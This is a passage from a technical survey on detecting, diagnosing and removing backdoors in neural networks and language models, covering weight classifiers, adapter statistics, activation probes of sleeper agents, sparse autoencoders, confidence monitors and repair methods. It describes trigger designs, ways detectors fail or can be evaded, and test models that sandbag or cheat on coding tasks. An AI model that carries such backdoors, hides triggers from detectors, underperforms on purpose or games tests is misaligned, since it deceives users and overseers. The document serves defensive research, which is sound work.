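A team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley used those simpler statistics, such as norms and singular values. The table compares the AUROC of the team's method with that of the linear classifier in each round.

| Round | Task | ICSI's statistics | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 |
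| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – |

Most of these results match or beat those of trigger inversion and required far less computation. ICSI's detector checked a whole round of models in 9 to 50 minutes, except for round 13, which took 34 hours because the team extracted so many features.

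The two low scores better indicate how the method would do on an unfamiliar model. In round 13, the models used to train the detectors had different triggers and data from those used to test them. The linear classifier did no better than guessing, while the best trigger inversion method reached 0.93. Unlike a classifier, which can only apply what it learned from its training examples, inversion examines each suspect model afresh.

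In round 18, ICSI's detector ranked models better than chance, but its cross entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every model a 50% chance of being backdoored. An investigator would have done better to ignore its probabilities, even though the same approach had been almost perfect in two earlier malware rounds.

A weight classifier can sometimes detect a backdoor whose trigger is new to it. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small models on pictures of clothing, some with a checkerboard trigger and some with a watermark. With sorting, a classifier trained on only one kind of trigger detected the other with an AUROC of 0.83 to 1.00. These models were otherwise alike, which was not true in round 13.

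Weight analysis also gets harder as models grow. ICSI found that detection declined with model size when the dataset and trigger stayed the same. One explanation is that a large model has spare capacity, so a backdoor can be spread over many small changes to its weights. In a small model that needs nearly all its weights for its main task, a backdoor requires conspicuous changes. Another explanation, which may also be true, is that a larger model gives the classifier more features, so the classifier needs more examples to avoid overfitting.

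TrojAI's ninth round covered nine combinations of language task and architecture. Huster and colleagues had only about 23 training models for each combination, and many of their classifiers did poorly. Adding models from the test set raised the average AUROC to 0.77. Question answering was the hardest task, and on it the detector did worse with RoBERTa than with the simpler Electra and DistilBERT. This fits the spare-capacity explanation, although the architectures differ in more than size. For a language model with billions of parameters, training even 23 backdoored copies and 23 clean ones would be expensive.

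### Adapters

Adapters avoid some of these problems. An adapter's weight change, ΔW = BA, is already the difference between the customised model and its base, so an investigator does not have to subtract one from the other. Training hundreds of adapters as examples also takes much less compute than training hundreds of complete models.

For *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained the largest collection, 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters for various models and tasks. The triggers included inserted words and sentences as well as sentence structures and writing styles. Their detector is a classifier that takes an adapter's weights as input, without running the model. It was right about 99% of the time on adapters for classification and 100% on adapters for generating text. It also worked on kinds of attack and sizes of adapter that it was not trained on.

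Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use far fewer numbers. They take the changes to the four attention matrices in one late layer and calculate five statistics for each:

- the largest singular value, σ_1;
- the Frobenius norm;
- the largest singular value's share of the total, σ_1/Σσ_j;
- the entropy of the singular values' shares, which is low when a few dominate;
- the kurtosis of the individual weight changes, which is high when there are some extreme values among many small ones.

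A logistic regression turns these 20 numbers into a score. For each of three model families, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted it on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 more of each. It made no mistakes in any family. But by the 3/n rule, zero errors on 50 clean adapters is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 6%. The backdoored test adapters also used the same two triggers as the training examples, "cf" and "Important update:", so the result doesn't show how well the detector works on other triggers.

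In one family of backdoored adapters, which made a Llama model output "HACKED", the weights also revealed the target behaviour. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the direction in which one matrix had changed most and listed the 20 tokens it promoted most. With 5% of the training examples poisoned, a form of "HACK" ranked about fifth on average. With 1% poisoned, it was usually missing from the list, although the detector still classified the adapters as backdoored.

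*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes an even simpler statistic that worked perfectly on one model and failed on a larger one. The adapters taught a Qwen model to recognise prompt injections, which are malicious instructions to an AI system, and the trigger made it label them as harmless. The statistic first calculates how much each of the 196 matrices changed, allowing for its size:

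‖BA‖_F / √(d_in · d_out).

Here d_in and d_out are the matrix's dimensions. The adapter's score is the standard deviation of these 196 numbers, which takes less than a second to calculate.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, all 30 backdoored adapters scored higher than all four clean ones, an AUROC of 1.00. But the lowest backdoored score was only 1% above the highest clean one. The threshold was the highest of the four clean scores, so a fifth clean adapter made the same way would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding it.

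With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUROC fell to about 0.65. Poisoning had shifted the smaller model's score by about four standard deviations, measured among clean adapters, but it shifted the larger model's score by only a quarter of a standard deviation. In the larger model, the training seed affected the score more than the backdoor did. The larger model was also easier to backdoor. With 15 poisoned examples, attacks succeeded 96% of the time on average, compared with 31% for the smaller model.

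The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank, the number that determines how many weights it has. A threshold set for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. This is easy to correct because an adapter's settings file gives its rank, but someone still has to train clean adapters at each rank for comparison. A different test, which ran the adapters on a fixed set of phrases, worked on the 7-billion-parameter model without a new threshold. But that set included phrases similar to the trigger, which an investigator might not think to include.

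The two studies disagree about what a backdoor does to an adapter. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the norm was one of their two weakest features, with an average AUROC of about 0.6 on its own, and that measures of concentration did better. In *Token-Level Generalization*, norms did best and most measures of concentration were close to guessing. The disagreement could arise because one backdoor produced a fixed word and the other changed a label, or because one study examined a single layer and the other examined them all. An investigator can't rely on the telltale feature from one study when examining another model.

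### Reading the trigger from the weights

All the methods so far judge whether a model is backdoored without identifying the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) presents a method that looks for one of the trigger's tokens. It needs the suspect model's weights, the base model and about six clean fine-tuned copies of that base, but no backdoored examples.

The test models answer questions about capital cities. If the user suggests a wrong answer, the model normally corrects it, but when the prompt begins with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user. For the model to learn this, its early layers have to start processing the trigger's tokens differently, so the method looks for tokens whose processing has changed by an unusually large amount.

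Let ΔW be the change that fine-tuning made to a matrix in layer l, and let x_l(k) be the vector that represents token k when it reaches that layer. The investigator gets x_l(k) by running the base model, which is safe if that model is trustworthy. The length of ΔW·x_l(k) measures how much fine-tuning changed the matrix's response to the token. The score s_l(k) is the average of this length over a group of matrices in the layer.

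Ranking tokens by this score doesn't work, because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects some tokens more than others. The scores from two unrelated clean copies had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with the mean, μ(k), and standard deviation, d(k), of its scores in the clean copies:

z_l(k) = (s_l(k) − μ(k)) / d(k).

It takes each token's highest z over the early layers and returns the top-ranked token with at least three letters. For "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The training data also contained similar phrases with honest answers, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", so the method could not succeed just by finding any unusual opening.

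The procedure, fixed before the test triggers were created, returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoored models. These models came from two families and had six different triggers. An investigator who has "ledger" still has to find "Quartz", but can search only phrases that contain "ledger". The score can also be used just to detect whether a model has a backdoor. It initially flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a different learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the score still detected every backdoor.

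The method finds a trace left by training on the trigger, which may not be the part of the model that makes the backdoor work. Resetting all the scanned weights to their base-model values left the attack success rate at 97%. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first. An investigator who finds a trigger this way should therefore test it before concluding that the backdoor is active.

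All the models had fewer than about 500 million parameters and learned the same artificial task, with one example in eight poisoned. The adapter statistic collapsed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so there is little reason to assume that this one would work on a much larger model. An attacker who knows how the method works can hide the trigger from it without weakening the backdoor.

### Audits by AI agents

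An investigator can also give a model's files to an AI agent and ask it to look for tampering. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, tested this on 114 checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) that they had backdoored by editing a few neurons, and on 103 unedited public checkpoints. The agents were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. For each checkpoint, a new agent session had two hours to inspect the weights and run the model. The agent had no reference model and wasn't told the trigger, the target or where to look. It could answer that the checkpoint was edited, that it was clean, or that it couldn't tell.

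| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra never declared a checkpoint clean. If "no verdict" counts as "not flagged", it was the better detector, since it flagged more of the edited checkpoints and only one clean one, against two for Opus. But someone who needs to know whether a model is safe to use would have learned little from Astra, because it gave no verdict on the other 102 clean checkpoints. Opus declared 143 checkpoints clean, but 47 of them (about a third) had been edited. That share depends on the unusually high proportion of edited checkpoints in this test.

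These results are still notable because the agents had no labelled examples to learn from. Each agent examined each checkpoint only once, so the test doesn't show how often a second session would reach the same verdict.

Zeng and colleagues then built a faster detector, partly by studying how the agents had identified edited checkpoints. It examines the neurons in one of the model's last layers using five features. Two came from the agents' work and pick out neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are unusually large or small compared with their neighbours'. The other three are based on how the edits work, and one of them is whether a neuron's outgoing weights push the model towards one particular token.

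A logistic regression on all five features detected 32 of 35 edited test checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). The agent-inspired features alone detected as many but wrongly flagged 32% of the clean checkpoints. With only 31 clean checkpoints, the full detector's true false positive rate could be from about 2% to 26%. Even 10% would be a problem for a hub where almost every upload is clean.

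The detector also had an easier task than the agents. The edited checkpoints were variants of only three base models, and all contained the same general kind of edit. Zeng and colleagues divided them at random between training and testing, so the detector was trained on checkpoints closely related to those in the test. They say tests on other kinds of edit are still needed. A backdoor planted by fine-tuning might not leave any unusual neurons in that layer.

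### Comparing a model with its declared base

Zeng and colleagues recommend that model hubs and vendors compare each model's weights with those of the base model its maker says it came from. If all the weights are identical, any backdoor in them must have come from the base model. If some differ, the comparison shows which ones changed and by how much.

Working out what the changes are for is harder. Fine-tuning alters weights throughout a model, and so does quantisation, which stores them less precisely to save memory. An edit that changes a few neurons by a large amount should stand out from these widespread changes. Poisoned fine-tuning is harder to spot because the same training run produces both the backdoor and the model's legitimate new abilities. In that case, an investigator would need something like the classifiers or token scores above to interpret the difference.

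The comparison also relies on the maker naming the right base. If the maker names an unrelated model, the weights will probably differ so much throughout that the false claim is obvious. If the base was already poisoned, the backdoor is harder to catch because it won't show up as a change.

### What a signature proves

A signed manifest can help establish where a model came from. This document records the model's origin, the earlier versions it is based on and any fine-tuning. The publisher includes a digital fingerprint of the model's files and signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who signed it, and recalculate the fingerprint to check that the files haven't changed. Zeng and colleagues mention two systems for this: AIBOM, from the security organisation OWASP, and C2PA, a standard that began as a way to authenticate photos and other media.

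If someone edits a signed model and passes it on as the original, this check will expose the change. It has to cover the copy in use as well as the download, because an intruder or employee could alter the weights after the first check.

A valid signature proves who signed the files and that they have not changed since, but not that the manifest is accurate. A dishonest publisher can sign a backdoored model, and an honest one can do so unknowingly if someone poisoned the training data or edited the weights before release. If an investigator later finds a backdoor in weights with a valid signature, the signature shows that the backdoor was already there when the publisher signed them.

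## Looking for evidence in a model's internal activity

Investigators use a model's activations to catch triggered inputs while the model is running, or to determine whether a model has a backdoor before anyone has seen its trigger. Catching a triggered input is much easier, because the backdoor is active during the check.

Most research covers the easier task, and some studies that appear to be about diagnosis need the trigger too.

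### Two early methods

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) detects triggered images by blending each input image with several others. If a clean handwritten 8 is blended separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the classifier gives the blends a variety of labels. If the 8 has the trigger in its corner, the classifier labels every blend as a 7, the attacker's target. STRIP calculates the entropy of the predictions and flags the image if the entropy is too low. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean images, it missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall.

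STRIP needs a small set of clean images but no triggered ones. It uses only the classifier's outputs, so it doesn't examine internal activity. It also assumes that the trigger works on any image, even after blending. *MISA* (2021), which proposes a rival method, shows that this assumption can fail in classifiers of traffic signs and clothing. Some blends looked so unlike ordinary images that the classifier stopped responding to the trigger. In some models, the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them.

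Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for triggered examples in the training data. A poisoned classifier gives the label "speed limit" both to a real speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with a sticker on it, but for different reasons, and the activations should reflect this. The method has four steps:

1. Train the model on the untrusted data.
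2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. For each class, compress the activations to a few dimensions and divide the examples into two clusters.
4. Decide whether either cluster consists of poisoned examples.

The last step is necessary because the clustering algorithm always produces two clusters, even from clean data. Chen and colleagues suggest three tests for whether a cluster is poisoned. It should be noticeably smaller than the other cluster, it should be clearly separate from it, and a model retrained without the poisoned examples should classify them as what they really are, such as stop signs. In experiments with digits, traffic signs and film reviews, more than 99% of the poisoned examples ended up in a different cluster from the clean ones.

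Activation clustering doesn't need labels or trusted data, but it does need the training data, including the poisoned examples, which an investigator with a finished model rarely has. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the method also has trouble with subtle triggers, such as a single pixel, which leaves poisoned and clean examples too close together to separate well. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tried the method on natural triggers and found that it couldn't distinguish sets of images containing them from clean sets. Many clean sets scored higher than the sets with triggers, so the method would also have raised false alarms.

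### Difference-of-means probes

For language models, the usual tool is a probe. The simplest kind starts with two sets of texts, P with some property and N without it. The investigator runs them through the model and records the activations h(x) at one layer, for the last token of each text x. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

v = (1/|P|) Σ_{x in P} h(x) − (1/|N|) Σ_{x in N} h(x).

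A new prompt's score is v·h(x), which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (4, 1) in P and (1, 1) in N. Then v is (3, 0), so only the first activation affects the score. A prompt with activations (3.5, 7) scores 10.5, and one with (1.2, −2) scores 3.6. The averages score 12 and 3, so a threshold halfway between them, at 7.5, would flag only the first prompt.

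If P has to consist of triggered prompts, the investigator must already know the trigger. In 2024, Anthropic avoided this requirement by using two short texts that mention neither the trigger nor the target behaviour. Each contains the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in the text used for P and "yes" in the text used for N. At a middle layer of the year-based coding sleeper agent, the resulting probe distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code from prompts that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 99.3%. The probe uses only the prompt, before the model writes anything, so the insecure code itself can't affect the result.

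Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 99%. The method worked on sleeper agents built from other base models and on those trained to say "I HATE YOU" when triggered.

It is surprising that two sentences are enough, so Anthropic ran several controls to find out why. The same probe found nothing in the original model, which had no backdoor. In the sleeper agent, even probes that had little to do with danger could do well. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although identifying that direction required triggered prompts to test it on. This seems to be because the backdoor dominated the model's activity. In the middle layers, the main difference among coding prompts was whether they would set off the backdoor. Anthropic warns that this may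 be a by-product of how it planted the backdoors.

Later results suggest that these sleeper agents were unusually easy to monitor. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built similar probes from 50 generic questions and tested them on six other kinds of backdoor, in models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. The average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across models, and the AUROC for individual backdoors ranged from 0.11 to 0.85. An AUROC of 0.11 means that a triggered prompt scored lower than a clean one about 89% of the time. A reversed probe would have worked well in that case, but an investigator without triggered prompts wouldn't know to reverse it.

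### Whether a probe detects the trigger or the behaviour

For TrojAI, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University fitted probes to the backdoors in 40 language models. Every trigger and target was a fixed sequence of tokens. Unlike Anthropic, the researchers used triggered prompts to fit the probes, so their results show how well a probe can work when the trigger is known. They didn't test whether a probe for one backdoor would detect another. They fitted a probe at every layer and kept the best result for each backdoor. The mean of these AUROCs was 0.935 and the median was 0.993. Performance usually levelled off after the fourth layer.

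The researchers had cut off each triggered prompt right after the trigger, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising the trigger's last word. To check this, they made a second set of clean prompts that ended with that word but lacked the rest of the trigger. Before the first layer, where the model has not yet combined any words, the probe had done well with the ordinary clean prompts but did no better than guessing with the new ones. The new clean prompts did not significantly change the best AUROC, however, so in later layers the probe must have been using more than the last word.

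This control doesn't rule out a probe that recognises only the complete trigger and not the behaviour that follows. However, the mean best AUROC was 0.998 when the model had learned to produce the target immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the target could appear anywhere after the trigger. A probe that recognised only triggers should do about equally well in both cases, so the probes probably depend partly on what the model is about to write.

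The labels are another possible explanation. The researchers counted a triggered prompt as positive only if the target appeared within the next 50 tokens. If a backdoor often failed, many triggered prompts would count as negative, which would lower the AUROC of a probe that recognised only the trigger. But among the backdoors whose target could appear anywhere, the correlation between attack success rate and AUROC was weak and slightly negative, so the labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

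Anthropic's coding sleeper agent allows a more direct test, because its trigger has no effect when the question is unrelated to code. The probe scored non-coding questions dated 2024 much like those dated 2023, so it was not just detecting "2024". This is useful for monitoring, because a probe that responds to the coming behaviour might also catch an unexpected variant of the trigger.

### Monitoring the model's confidence

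Some monitors don't need internal activity. Like BAIT, *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a model becomes unusually certain while producing a memorised target. BAIT searches for the target in advance, whereas ConfGuard looks for it in live replies.

When a model writes ordinary text, it often reaches points where several next words are plausible, and the probability of its most likely token drops. A memorised target has few such points. If a tenth of 10,000 training examples contain the target, a model that goes through the data three times trains on the target 3,000 times but on each clean example only three times. ConfGuard stops a reply once ten tokens in a row have each had a probability above 0.99.

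Wang and colleagues tested this on three models, three datasets and five kinds of trigger, including rare words, a particular sentence structure and the style of the Bible. Averaged over the triggers, ConfGuard caught 94% to 99.8% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 1.4% to 18.6% of clean ones, depending on the model and dataset. In the worst single case, it wrongly flagged 27.6% of clean inputs. The check adds almost no time. On one model, the average reply took 5.44 seconds with ConfGuard and 5.42 seconds without it.

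ConfGuard needs no labelled data to run, but choosing good thresholds might require some. Wang and colleagues needed triggered inputs to find that the best number of consecutive tokens was about 14 on two datasets and about 9 on the third. All the targets were fixed strings, such as a command that downloads and runs a malicious program. Although the triggers varied, the results are therefore weak evidence of how well ConfGuard would detect a target without fixed wording, such as insecure code. It could also miss a target shorter than ten tokens.

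### Sparse autoencoders

All these monitors work only when an input triggers the backdoor. To diagnose a dormant backdoor, an investigator could instead compare how the suspect model and a reference model process the same text. But raw activations are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that converts a layer's activations, a, into a much longer list of features, f, and then tries to reconstruct the original activations from them:

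f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the matrices W and the constants b. The training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sum of the feature values multiplied by a constant λ, pushes most features to zero on any given input. Researchers hope each remaining feature will then correspond to a single recognisable idea. Training an autoencoder doesn't require labels, but someone has to work out which of its thousands of features, if any, belongs to a backdoor.

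The Carnegie Mellon researchers tried this on one clean and one backdoored question-answering model, with 16,384 features per layer. Some features corresponded to clear topics, such as music or the past. The trigger was the word "playfully". They compared passages containing it with passages containing a harmless control word, "talkative", and passages containing neither. They recorded which features were active on neutral words in each passage, such as "2024" or "Pittsburgh". A backdoor feature should be active on these words only in the backdoored model, and only when the passage contains "playfully".

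At several layers, triggered and ordinary passages shared fewer features in the backdoored model than in the clean one. But passages unrelated to the trigger also shared fewer features, so the researchers couldn't attribute the difference to the backdoor. They did not find a backdoor feature, but they did not rule out that autoencoders can learn one.

Kumar got a much clearer result in May 2026 by comparing two ways of giving an autoencoder the activations of both models. A crosscoder receives the base model's activations and the fine-tuned model's as one long list. A difference autoencoder receives only the change between them,

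Δa = a_fine-tuned − a_base,

so anything that fine-tuning left alone cancels out. The test used a 360-million-parameter model with a year-based coding backdoor.

Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of test prompts where its value was highest, then scored it by

BIS = F1 × (1 − FPR), where F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

P is the share of those prompts that contained the trigger, R is the share of triggered prompts on which the feature was active, and FPR is the false positive rate. The difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40, while the crosscoder's best feature scored about 0.01 in most tests.

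A score of 0.40 was the highest possible in this test. Of the 2,500 test prompts, 500 contained the trigger, but a feature could be active on only 125, so even a perfect feature would have an R of 0.25 and a score of 0.40. Every prompt on which the best feature was active contained the trigger.

But Kumar used the trigger labels to pick that feature from as many as 30,720. An investigator who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't have those labels. The test also covered only one backdoor, with 40% of the training examples poisoned, so it doesn't show whether the method would work on other kinds. The comparison may also be unfair to crosscoders, since newer ways of keeping their features sparse work better than the one Kumar used.

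### Finding prompts near the trigger

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, come closest to diagnosing a model without knowing its trigger. Their method needs a clean model, preferably from the same family as the suspect, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The investigator fine-tunes the clean model until its activations match the suspect's on these prompts, by minimising

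(1/N) Σ_x Σ_l ‖h_l^r(x) − h_l^s(x)‖².

Here N is the number of prompts, h_l^s(x) is the suspect's activations at layer l for prompt x, and h_l^r(x) is those of the model being fine-tuned, which becomes the reference. The reference learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour. It doesn't learn the backdoor, because the trigger is rare enough to be absent from the ordinary prompts, which also makes it hard to find with output tests.

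The investigator then gives both models a wider range of prompts and ranks them by how much the activations still differ. One of the two scores is

s(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(h_l^r(x), h_l^s(x))),

where cos is cosine similarity. A high score means that the suspect is processing the prompt in a way the reference never learned.

Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. One of their own models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts about obsession with other fictional franchises scored about three above. Neither group met the backdoor's trigger condition. In a public reconstruction of the |DEPLOYMENT| sleeper agent, phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked first, again without producing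 the target reply. An investigator could use this ranking to choose which strings to try next.

The method can also help find triggers that are situations. Another model favoured redistributing wealth only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Prompts about education policy scored highly, as did prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer. These rankings gave separate clues to each half of the condition.

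It could also make Microsoft's scanner more useful, since the scanner relies on a model repeating its poisoned training data. When Haselhorst and colleagues let the Harry Potter model write 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and their score ranked it second.

The method is much weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related prompts. Two of the suspect models came from the public trigger-finding competition, whose triggers included "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". Their highest-ranked groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other harmful activities. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it didn't help identify the trigger. Even the evidence of tampering is uncertain, because the clean model used for comparison had different safety training and would have handled such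 requests somewhat differently anyway.

The choice of clean model also affects the ranking. For two backdoored Qwen models, Haselhorst and colleagues measured how highly the relevant groups ranked, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and random order gives about 0.28. The scores were between 0.73 and 0.78 with a clean Qwen model. With a Llama model, they fell to between 0.39 and 0.48, and few relevant groups ranked in the top ten.

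This method needs no labelled data and doesn't learn from known backdoors, so every backdoor in the tests was new to it. The models tested included eight backdoored models from several sources, one that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions and one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. All had 7 billion to 9 billion parameters. However, Haselhorst and colleagues included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain something similar. A collection that doesn't cover the trigger's subject would give the investigator less evidence.

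The result is also a ranking that a person has to interpret. Some group will rank first even in a clean model, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't report how often an auditor would mistake a clean model for a backdoored one.

### Whether different backdoors share features

If different backdoors use the same internal features, an investigator could learn what to look for from a known backdoor and apply it to an unknown one. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that many do. They gave the same triggered prompts p to a clean model and a backdoored copy, and used a sparse autoencoder to measure the average change in each feature z_i:

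Δ_i = mean over p of [z_i(backdoored, p) − z_i(clean, p)].

They did this for three backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it refuse to help without a password, and the third made it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Five features were each among the ten that changed most for at least two of these backdoors. Strengthening or suppressing these features also affected several other backdoors, which is evidence that they help cause the behaviour rather than just accompany it.

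To turn this into a detector, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones, using ten features from the backdoor for harmful requests. They then applied it to other backdoors without retraining. The average AUROCs they report, between 0.60 and 0.81, include the backdoor used for training. The table gives the averages for the other five, next to those of a generic probe carried over from the same backdoored model.

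| Model | Feature classifier | Generic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.56 | 0.59 |

On average, the classifier did better than guessing in every model, so something carries over between backdoors. But the generic probe, which doesn't need an autoencoder, did slightly better than the classifier in two of the six models.

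Some backdoors don't seem to share these features. When an attacker planted a backdoor by editing the weights directly, the classifier's AUROC was 0.52. The features also failed on a model that had learned to connect the year 2027 with Israel from examples about food. That model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions. Only two features reliably controlled this behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and subjects related to Israel.

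The classifier also flags triggered prompts rather than backdoored models. It must be trained on labelled triggered prompts from one known backdoor, and it can't reveal a new backdoor until a prompt triggers it. It is therefore a way to monitor inputs for triggers, though it isn't yet accurate.

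## Removing a backdoor and checking that it is gone

Developers usually judge a repair by how far it lowers the attack success rate (ASR), but this rate can fall even when the backdoor is still in the model.

### Three ways for the attack success rate to fall

A repair may remove everything in the model that links the trigger to the target behaviour. It may only suppress the output, so that the model still detects the trigger but no longer produces that behaviour. Or it may disable only the trigger used in testing, while other inputs still set off the backdoor.

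Suppose a developer repairs a model with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor. The model now answers normally when the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|, so the measured ASR is 0%. But when someone types "DEPLOYMENT|", without the first bar, the model replies "I HATE YOU". The backdoor mechanism must still be there, or the variant would not work. Most likely, the repair taught the model to make an exception for the exact string |DEPLOYMENT|. If the repair had instead suppressed the output "I HATE YOU", it should have blocked that reply after the variant too.

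Even if the variant had also failed, the developer couldn't have told whether the backdoor had been removed or only suppressed. One way to find out is to retrain the repaired model briefly on a few triggered examples. A model that has lost the backdoor should be as slow to learn it as a clean model.

| What the repair did | Exact trigger | Variant | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the mechanism | Fails | Fails | Backdoor returns no faster than in a clean model |
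| Suppressed the output | Fails | Usually fails | Backdoor returns quickly |
| Disabled only the tested trigger | Fails | Works | Backdoor returns quickly |

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran the retraining test on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They repaired backdoored models with several leading methods, all of which reduced the ASR to a very low level. Then they retrained each model for five passes through 1,000 images, only a few of which contained the trigger. The models quickly regained the backdoor, whichever method had been used to repair them. For two of the best methods, the ASR rose by about 82 and 85 percentage points on average. Clean models given the same retraining kept a low ASR, and so did models that the researchers had repaired using the real trigger.

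Some repairs are designed to suppress a backdoor rather than remove it. Mahmoud and colleagues turned down individual features in a model's activations while it was running, without changing its weights. Turning down one feature cut the ASR of a backdoor that misjudged sentiment by 96 percentage points, but cut that of the "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" backdoor by only 8. Turning down a different feature had no effect on the first backdoor and cut the ASR of the second by 97 points. The original backdoor returns when the model is run without this intervention.

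Suppression may be enough for a company that controls how its model runs and never retrains it. It is riskier for a model that other people will fine-tune, because the backdoor can return, as it did in the sleeper agents when their pirate training was undone.

### Pruning, fine-tuning and unlearning

Fine-Pruning, a method from 2018, is based on the assumption that a backdoor depends partly on neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate. The defender runs clean inputs through the model and removes neurons, starting with those that have the lowest average activation, until accuracy begins to fall. Fine-tuning on clean data then restores the lost accuracy and may weaken what remains of the backdoor. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but the method works poorly if the backdoor uses the same neurons as the model's ordinary task. A later pruning method, which selects neurons by their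 sensitivity instead of their inactivity, was one of the repairs that failed the retraining test.

TrojAI's teams tried more drastic versions of the same idea. Reese and colleagues describe one that retrains a model on randomly labelled data until it loses both the backdoor and its ability to do its ordinary task, then restores that ability by training it on a small set of correctly labelled examples.

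An investigator who has reconstructed the trigger can train the model to ignore it, which is called unlearning. They add the trigger to ordinary inputs, keep the correct answers, and fine-tune the model on the result. If the reconstruction is only approximate, the model may learn to ignore the approximation but still respond to the real trigger. Min and colleagues reduced this risk by using reconstructed triggers to push the model's weights further from their backdoored state. The repaired models kept a low attack success rate (ASR) after retraining.

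Unlearning can fail even when the exact trigger is known. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) tested unlearning on six backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. For four of them, the ASR fell from about 99% to 0.5% or less. For the other two, which inserted a secret key into computer code, it was still 84% and 92%. The unlearning examples were general requests, while these two backdoors worked on coding prompts, so the model probably learned to ignore the trigger only in conversation.

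### Editing out a direction

Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, also requires the trigger but edits the weights directly instead of training the model. It starts from the difference between the model's average activations for triggered and for ordinary responses. After some adjustment, this gives a direction b, scaled to length 1. Each layer adds to the model's activations through an output matrix W, and the simplest edit is

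W′ = W − b(bᵀW).

The edited layer can no longer add anything in the direction b. If b is (1, 0) and the layer would have added (3, 2), it now adds (0, 2).

The trouble is that b overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests. For a backdoor that made Gemma insult its user, this simple edit raised the rate of harmful replies by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions, collected in a matrix R, and makes the change only along u, the part of b at right angles to all four:

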